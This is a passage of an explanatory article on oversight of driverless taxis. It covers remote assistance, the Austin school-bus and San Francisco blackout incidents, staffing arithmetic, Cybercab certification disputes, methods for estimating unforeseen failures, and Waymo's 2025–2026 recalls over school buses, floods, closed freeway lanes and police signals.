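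Waymo says it uses only remote assistance. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), staff do not watch the cars continuously. They respond to requests from the driving software, which can follow or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, a team in the United States that handles crashes and can move a stopped car. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* says the team's tool prompts the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, allowing them to drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office.

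Remote assistants can help only when a car's software detects a problem and requests help, so they cannot correct errors the software makes with high confidence. If it classifies a closed lane as open, it sends no request, and the assistant who would have recognised the cones at once never sees them. A company could have staff watch every car all the time, but it would need roughly one person per car on the road, and they would have the same trouble concentrating as safety drivers.

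Remote help is also too slow for emergencies. Waymo's typical one-way delay between car and assistant is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), a car travels 3 to 5 metres in that time. The assistant then needs at least a few seconds to look at the scene and answer, while the car travels another 20 metres every second. Remote help is therefore suitable only when the car can wait safely, which depends on where it has stopped.

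### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east along East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. No barrier separates the two directions of traffic, so Texas law required drivers on both sides to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

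The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three vehicles going the same way as the bus then passed it in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane beside the Waymo car before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the vehicle behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody crashed.

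The software had correctly stopped the car, but the human's answer led it to drive on. The car would have obeyed the law without help if it had waited until the bus folded in its stop arms.

Senator Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. Only staff abroad may work without an American licence. The delay from an American centre is typically a fraction of a second, whereas the Waymo car had already stopped for the bus and waited while other vehicles passed. The assistant may have had a poor view or taken the passing vehicles as a sign that the bus was not loading. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

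Waymo says its software can reject unsuitable advice. Zoox told the senator that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". A car can apply such a rule when it can check the advice against its own measurements. If an assistant suggests a path through a wall, the lidar detects the wall. In Austin, the car had requested help because its software was unsure about the bus's signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

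A company could make it harder for people to release a car than to keep it stopped. One assistant's answer might be enough to hold a car behind a possible school bus, while two would have to agree before it could pass. If each assistant wrongly said it wasn't a school bus once in 100 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. They would both be wrong much more often if they were looking at the same blurred image. Waiting for a second answer would matter little beside a school bus, but more in the middle of a busy junction.

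People outside Waymo noticed the wider pattern. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* lists at least 19 violations in Austin and at least six in Atlanta. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, but Waymo refused, and the district could not stop the cars itself.

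### The San Francisco blackout

The Austin incident involved one wrong answer, whereas on 20 December 2025 Waymo's remote assistants could not answer quickly enough. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights had gone dark across much of the city.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But the cars sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains. The company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger one, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals by its own count, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told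 its cars to pull over and park.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency crews handled at least two of these retrievals. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

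Waymo's figure is the number of successful crossings and the city's is the number of stalled cars, so dividing one by the other would not give a failure rate. Both figures can be correct, since the same car could cross several dark signals and then stall at the next.

Waymo had foreseen that traffic lights could go dark and had given its cars a reasonable rule for crossing those intersections, but it had not prepared enough for a large fleet requesting confirmation at the same time. The blackout was a common-cause failure because it both presented the driving software with an unusual situation and overloaded the people who were supposed to help with it.

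The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, discusses other ways remote assistance could fail in a blackout. The power cut might disable the mobile networks, leaving the cars unable to reach anyone. Even with a connection, the cars might reject every suggestion the assistants made. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also add to the delays caused by the shortage of staff. Some stranded Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Waymo's account of a backlog suggests that too many requests were at least part of the problem, but it does not rule out these other causes.

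Smith also questions whether a car that waits for help in a traffic lane should be classified as Level 4. He argues that if it pauses where a human driver would not, Level 3 might describe it better, because it depends on a person to resolve the problem.

### How many assistants does a fleet need?

A simple calculation shows how quickly a surge can overwhelm the staff. The average number of assistants busy at any moment is:

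cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every five hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The cars send 200 requests an hour, which take 200 minutes to answer. On average, about three assistants are busy at a time, so ten on duty would seem to be more than enough.

If a power cut made each car request help six times an hour, the cars would send 6,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 100 assistants busy.

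With only ten assistants, about 910 of the 1,000 cars would be stationary at any moment. A car that makes six requests an hour drives for nine minutes, then spends one minute getting an answer. Ten assistants can answer ten requests a minute, so they need 100 minutes to help every car once. Each car would drive for nine of those minutes and stand still for the other 91.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each request took a minute, they could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per car. According to TechYes, Waymo told Senator Markey that these exchanges "typically last only seconds". If the average were 15 seconds, the same staff could handle 5.6 requests per car per hour. That may be ample on an ordinary day, but a company also needs enough assistants for a blackout.

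Hiring enough people for the worst day would leave nearly all of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo has instead changed its software to give the cars information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It has also told the city that it now sorts problems by priority. Requiring fewer confirmations should prevent some queues, but people will then check fewer decisions in unusual conditions.

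### What companies declined to disclose

The calculation depends on how often cars request help. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven declined to say. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, while Tesla left the question out of its reply, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*.

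At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March, Waymo's representatives also would not tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, what the company's ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when it would add capacity. Waymo had published its worldwide staffing and fleet size two weeks earlier, but those figures do not show how many people were available on the night of the blackout.

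Senator Markey's office takes the companies' silence as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are, but the silence does not show that interventions are frequent. A simple count of requests could also mislead, because Waymo says its software resolves most of them before a person responds, according to Particle News. If Waymo published that share and the number of requests, outsiders could estimate how many cars would stop if the assistants became unavailable.

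The average one-way connection delays that companies disclosed ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 for May Mobility. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. Delay should matter less when staff are only advising a stationary car. It matters more for Tesla, because its staff can drive the cars remotely. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to reach someone standing close to the bumper.

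Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use assistants abroad. About half its remote workforce is in the Philippines, and those assistants need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo says it trains them in American road rules. The assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented that error.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey called for a federal investigation when the findings came out on 31 March. He also said he was working on legislation. No federal standard yet sets limits on connection delays, staff numbers or qualifications for remote assistance.

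### Passengers, police officers and firefighters

A passenger can notice things that a remote assistant would miss, such as the smell of smoke, and does not need to wait for the software to request help. But many passengers are reading, asleep or drunk, since not having to watch the road is part of what they pay for, and some cannot drive. A passenger who does notice a danger can usually only press a button. In the Wuhan stoppage, some passengers pressed theirs and still waited for traffic officers.

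Police officers and firefighters understand emergencies better than the other overseers, and they can act without a request from the car. But they usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and dealing with a stalled taxi takes time away from the emergency. School Bus Fleet reports that an officer in Austin had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo car, and that emergency crews have made at least six similar interventions.

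Officers also need a quick way to reach the company. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that the surge in requests during the blackout had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews as well. City officials said one response had taken almost an hour. The hotline, meant to help when cars got into trouble, became overloaded at the same time as remote assistance.

Waymo cars caused another large obstruction on 4 July 2026, when dozens stopped in San Francisco's streets during the Independence Day celebrations. Some ran out of battery in the heavy traffic and had to wait for tow trucks, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Later that month Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area congressman, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes as an attempt to set national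 standards. The bill would require companies to keep a 24-hour line open to the authorities, be able to remove disabled cars quickly, and obey orders to keep out of particular areas. Congress had not passed it when iXBT reported on it in July.

### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so a person who reaches a stranded car can drive it away. Tesla's Cybercab has neither, but passengers can press an emergency button that stops the car and connects them to an operator, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026).

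Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened its audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how Tesla certified the car and whether it did so by deciding that some federal standards did not apply. NHTSA estimates that the audit covers about 1,000 cars. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reported that Tesla was deploying that many, but the estimate is not a count of cars on the road.

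American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator checks afterwards. The federal brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires the main brakes to have a foot control, and Tesla's Cybercab has none. According to International Business Times, Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, does not think any reasonable interpretation of the standards would allow the car. Tesla maintains that it complies.

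On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, which Tesla was legally required to answer. One was whether Tesla had fitted a steering wheel and pedals for the certification tests and then removed them, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline but asked NHTSA to keep the whole reply confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contains no information about how the car complies with those standards. NHTSA had not announced a finding by early November.

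Zoox also certified its own car at first, but later applied for an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted it from parts of eight standards and allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 cars a year for commercial use. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its cars fully met the standards. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the 2,500 limit would not apply to the Cybercab, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

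NHTSA may soon remove part of the legal difficulty. On 26 June it proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only an automated system can drive, though they would still have to stop within the same distances as other cars. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), equipment on board would have to control the brakes, so a company could not rely on commands from outside the car. The agency extended the comment period by 30 days, to late August. Abraham (2026), in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*, notes that the existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes the change.

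There are good reasons to keep controls away from passengers. Somebody could press a brake pedal in fast traffic, by accident or as a joke. Thubron notes in *Future robotaxis may not need brake pedals under new proposal* that a pedal could also give passengers the illusion of control. The evidence on takeover times also supports withholding controls, since even people who know they may have to drive can need many seconds to take over, and a passenger who has been asleep is unlikely to do better.

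Removing the pedal still takes away a safeguard that a passenger could use without understanding why the software had failed, for example to stop a taxi rolling towards floodwater. NHTSA thinks passengers should have a way to tell the car to stop, but it does not propose to require any particular control. A button that sends a request to the driving software may not work if that software has failed. A button with its own connection to the brakes would still work, although a passenger who pressed it on a busy road could cause a rear-end crash.

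Emergency crews have a stronger case for some form of manual control. They usually deal with cars that have already stopped, and they may need to move one only a few metres to let an ambulance through. Tesla's guide for emergency crews says they can move a Cybercab with its touchscreen after a camera on the car checks their identification. Mechanical steering would let them push the car even if its computers had failed. The touchscreen needs power and working electronics, so it would have been no use on 4 July in the cars whose batteries had run flat.

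## Whether unforeseen failures can be found before they happen on the road

Emergency brakes, remote assistants and passengers can help only after the driving software has gone wrong. A company would depend on them less if its tests found failures before they happened on the road. Engineers can easily test for a failure they have thought of, but they have to search for the rest without knowing what they are looking for.

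### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the standard for systems that work as specified but handle some situations badly. It helps engineers organise the search for unforeseen failures by sorting driving situations according to whether the makers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car stops at a red light in clear weather | Area 2: low sun hides the colour of the light |
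| Unknown | Area 4: nobody considered the situation, but the car copes | Area 3: nobody considered the situation, and the car does something dangerous |

Nobody can give a current example from Area 3, because naming a situation moves it to Area 2. Before the Tempe crash, Area 3 included a pedestrian whom the car's software kept reclassifying as she crossed the road.

Engineers shrink Area 2 by improving the car or by keeping it away from situations they know it handles badly. They have to discover what is in Area 3 before they can shrink it. They can meet the standard without eliminating Area 3, but they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

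One tool for finding unforeseen failures is a scenario library, a catalogue of driving situations that engineers compile from crash reports, traffic law, hazard analyses and recordings of real driving. Each situation has variables, which for a car cutting in from the next lane might be the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, how sharply the car moves over and the road's grip. Ten values for each of these five variables give 100,000 versions of one manoeuvre, and three more variables with ten values each would give 100 million.

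Engineers can run many of these versions in simulation, using search programs to concentrate on those that nearly end in a crash. This can reveal unexpected failures in situations that someone has already described. But a simulated street contains only what programmers put into it. If the simulated road crews always space cones evenly, the tests will not show what the car does when a real crew leaves a wide gap.

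Supervised driving on public roads can produce situations that nobody thought to program. Its weakness is that rare situations may never come up. If a situation occurs on average once in *m* miles, a fleet that drives *n* miles has this chance of missing it altogether:

e^(−n/m)

Companies testing in California drove about 9 million miles in the latest reporting year. Over those 9 million miles, the chance of never encountering a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles is e^(−0.9), or 41 per cent. Waymo's driverless fleet covers about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would encounter the same situation about five times a quarter. Many rare failures will therefore first appear in the taxi service, with no safety driver at the wheel.

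### Estimating how much remains unseen

Statisticians can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of events

If test drivers record 1,000 surprising events, and 300 of them are of kinds seen only once, the chance that the next surprising event will be of a new kind is about 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30 per cent.

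The reason is that 300 of the 1,000 events were the only ones of their kind, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. The next event on the road should therefore be new about 30 per cent of the time. If only five kinds had occurred once, the estimate would be 0.5 per cent, and the company would have reason to think that it had met most of the kinds of event that happen regularly on its roads.

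The estimate covers how often new events occur but not how much harm they do, so the remaining 0.5 per cent could include the deadliest failure. The estimate also depends on how people sort the events. An engineer who counts all closed lanes as one kind of event will get a lower estimate than one who separates lanes closed by cones from lanes closed by a patrol car.

The method also assumes that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. The first assumption fails when several cars that share software make the same mistake at the same roadworks on the same night, so that a single new failure looks like a familiar one. The second fails when the fleet moves to a snowy city or gets a major software update.

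### Why fixing surprises may lower risk slowly

Koopman argues that a company can fix every surprise it meets and still make little progress. This would happen if the danger came from a huge number of kinds of surprise, each extremely rare, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. Nearly every surprise would then be new, and fixing it would remove almost none of the risk. If a few kinds caused most of the danger instead, the company would soon meet them all.

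Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's present pace, and at first meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Suppose engineers perfectly fix each kind of surprise the first time it appears. The table shows the share of the original risk that remains.

| Source of the risk | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equally common kinds | 0.7% | Almost none | Almost none |
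| Half from 10 kinds, half from 100,000 | 54% | 50% | 49.5% |
| 100,000 equally common kinds | 99.95% | 99.8% | 98% |

With 100,000 kinds of fault, engineers would repair nearly 2,000 in ten years and reduce the risk by 2 per cent. In the middle row, which may be more realistic, the risk halves within a year and then hardly changes, so early progress would be a poor guide to later progress.

The Good–Turing estimate can help a company find out whether its fleet faces ten kinds of surprise or 100,000. Either fleet would meet about 50 surprises in the first three months. If there were 100,000 kinds, nearly all of those surprises would be of a kind seen only once, but hardly any would be if there were only ten.

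Koopman assumes that each repair covers only one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds fell into 100 families of 1,000, and one repair fixed a whole family, the remaining risk would drop to 61 per cent in three months and 14 per cent in a year. Some repairs do work this way. A neural network retrained on many coned-off lanes may also handle layouts it was not trained on, and a brake that responds to distance covers every kind of solid obstacle.

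The argument also fails if the car can detect an unfamiliar situation and respond safely, because engineers then do not need to have encountered that situation before. Koopman himself recommends building cars that can do this. The usual response is to slow down or stop, which works only where stopping is safe. A long list of rare dangers may also matter little if together they hurt few people. Those who cite the road record as evidence would point out that a car could still have all its rare failures and do less harm than human drivers.

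The table assumes, in the company's favor, that every repair works and that no repair or update introduces a new fault. Waymo's recalls are a test of both assumptions. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect in a filing with NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, so it mostly carries out recalls by sending them new software or restricting where they drive.

### School buses and a software update

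Waymo's cars have features meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company released software on 20 August 2025 with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With this software, the features led some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus to drive on while its lights were still flashing, because the cars calculated that they were obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.

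NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A driverless car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry after seeing a news report. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

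The same day, Waymo's monitoring detected an incident, possibly the same one, that the company later identified as the first with this cause. In October its engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in such incidents. They installed a repair across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

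A scenario library that included a stopped school bus might not have exposed this fault. The cars drove on only when the older features and the new prediction method combined in particular circumstances. The older features had not caused this behaviour before, and the new method might also have passed its tests. Engineers could have found the problem by repeating every school-bus test with each new release, but only if one of those tests made the software calculate that the car was in the way.

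BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's schools counted at least five more violations after the repair. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

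Those later incidents may have had causes other than a failed repair. In the Austin incident of January 2026, for example, the car drove on after a remote assistant's mistake. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging. But most American schools close for the summer, and a car receives a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation.

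### Flooded roads

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. Press reports had left it unclear whether Waymo's cars missed floodwater, misjudged its depth, or detected it and drove on anyway, and the recall report largely settles this for one incident.

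The sensors had therefore provided a warning, but the software responded to it wrongly. In its filing, Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads but does not explain why the software did this. Perhaps the software's designers wanted to avoid stopping in fast traffic, which is often dangerous. An independent water sensor with its own connection to the brakes would have stopped the car but left it in the lane.

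Waymo responded the same day by changing its operating limits, using weather controls and new maps to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This took hours instead of weeks because it didn't have to repair the software first. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles on 6 May.

Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May. If any of the cars that led to the pause entered floodwater after 20 April, the new limits were not strict enough. Such limits are hard to set because a street can flood where neither the map nor the forecast shows a risk.

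### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had foreseen that closed lanes might cause difficulty. Baron reports that when Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, its software engineering director, Kreitmann, mentioned that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The table below shows what happened in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
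| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software across the fleet |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| 29 July | Cars return to freeways in Phoenix, by press accounts |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
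| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break, and Waymo tightens its operating limits |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The dates up to 25 June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's filing as amended on 2 July. Waymo says that in the May incidents the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or done both. A car might, for instance, move into an empty coned-off lane to get away from a lorry. Waymo's account supports Riggs's suggestion that the cars could identify the parts of a scene but not what they meant together, though it doesn't rule out plain misperception.

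One of the passengers that month was Elliot Slade, who was riding through San Francisco with his fiancée. He told CBS News that their taxi sped up in a construction zone with signs, lights and police nearby, and that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential street.

Waymo's new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it detected that it might already be in one. The company also made it easier for remote assistants to help cars in that position.

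Sources disagree about when the cars returned to freeways. Waymo's filing gives 25 June as the date freeway operations began to resume. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July, starting in Phoenix, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* also gives July. All three could be right if the cars first returned without paying passengers, but the filing does not specify who was aboard.

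The November dates are harder to reconcile. The California DMV says three cars entered the Burlingame closure on 5 November. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the recall Waymo filed on 19 November (26E086) lists eight incidents up to 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Burlingame cars may be among the eight, in which case another three made the same mistake four days later. Or the DMV and Waymo may have given different dates for the same incident.

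Waymo's cars entered closed lanes even after the company had tightened its operating limits. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the recall filing as saying that Waymo acted on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins calls this a software update, but Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes it as a change to where and when the cars could operate, which fits the quoted words better. Such limits reduce how many closures the cars meet but do not help a car that meets one anyway. On 9 November, three cars drove into coned-off lanes. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

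### The police traffic break

The incident on 6 November involved a traffic break, a manoeuvre that even some human drivers find strange. One or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic behind them so that crews can clear the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California. He still slowed down and stayed back, because an officer weaving across the lanes with flashing lights probably did not want him to pass.

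California Highway Patrol officers were holding traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while there was debris on the road. Freedom Bunker reports that a Waymo car sped past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers before it stayed back. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

Hogan thinks the car would probably have avoided hitting anything, but the officers had promised the people ahead an empty road. A distance sensor would have registered that road as clear, just as it would a coned-off lane.

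### California's ban and the rules behind it

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that allow it to restrict part of a driverless service for public safety. In 2023 it suspended Cruise's whole driverless permit. Under the new rules it could bar Waymo from freeways and leave the city service running. The rules also let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations.

The 11 November order, made public on 17 November, covers commercial service and driverless testing. It has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May.

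Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, but ordinary driving would produce the evidence slowly. Its cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or about one every four days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that new software had cut that rate by 90 per cent, the whole fleet would need about 109 days of similar freeway driving without an incident. A test fleet that drove a tenth as far each day would need about three years.

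Waymo can, however, test closures without waiting to meet them by chance. It can send test cars to roadworks, or set out cones on a closed track in hundreds of arrangements. Engineers can't run such tests for hazards still in Area 3, so the main benefit of discovering a hazard is that moving it to Area 2 makes them possible.

### An officer hidden by passing traffic

Waymo's other recall of 19 November, number 26E087, concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. On 8 May 2026 an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. AutoSpies reports that when the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, this is the only crash Waymo has linked to the fault.

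A police officer's signal is among the hardest things for a driverless car to interpret. The car interpreted this one correctly, but its software stopped applying the instruction when it could not detect the officer. Uber's software had a similar flaw in Tempe, where it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

Test engineers might well have had an officer stop a car hundreds of times without having a lorry pass between the officer and the car. The missing test is easy to run once somebody has thought of it. Waymo began installing a repair in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each of the two November recalls covered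 all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

### Known situations and unknown failures

Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, floodwater, traffic cones and police officers long before these recalls, but they had not foreseen how the software would fail. A feature meant to keep cars out of a bus's way made them pass it, and an instruction lapsed because a vehicle blocked the view. In the terms used for the Therac-25, these were unforeseen causes of harms that designers had already listed.

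Passing a test with a school bus that has its stop arm out therefore doesn't justify putting all such situations in Area 1. The same bus can belong in Area 3 when it appears with a new software release and a particular pattern of traffic. The known areas contain the situations that engineers have described, and a short description covers many they have not tested.

The recalls only partly fit Koopman's argument. School buses and roadworks are too common to be the rare surprises in a heavy tail. But each closure arranges its signs, cones and vehicles differently, so roadworks may still include many layouts that are individually rare. That would explain why the June repair, which addressed the failures of April and May, did not prevent the incidents of October and November. An inadequate repair would explain them equally well, and the public filings are not detailed enough to show which explanation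 is right.

The school-bus recall shows more clearly why testing may not steadily reduce unknown failures. The August 2025 update introduced a new fault into thousands of cars. If updates add faults about as fast as engineers remove them, Area 3 stops shrinking, however many miles the fleet drives.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents in its November recall caused a collision or injury. It describes the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and, according to Potter, the incidents as "largely isolated". Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo made a similar point in June about the first freeway recall, which it had filed voluntarily after restricting its cars and notifying regulators. On this view, recalls are evidence that the company finds and corrects its mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

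The speed of some corrections supports this. Waymo changed its flood limits on the day of the incident and updated every driverless car in under two weeks in both November 2025 and June 2026. Through its own monitoring, Waymo also found the first school-bus incident that it links to the August update, even though the car had received no citation.

None of the 11 incidents led to a collision, but 11 is too few to rule out a substantial risk of one. If each incident had carried a 24 per cent chance of a collision, a run of 11 without one would still happen about one time in 20. The true risk is probably much lower, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding solid objects and many closed lanes are empty. But a collision at freeway speed with a person repairing the road would probably be fatal.

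The description "largely isolated" is also hard to reconcile with the filings, which list 24 closed-lane incidents between April and November. The reply also doesn't apply to the recall on manual traffic control, because Waymo discovered that fault through a crash.
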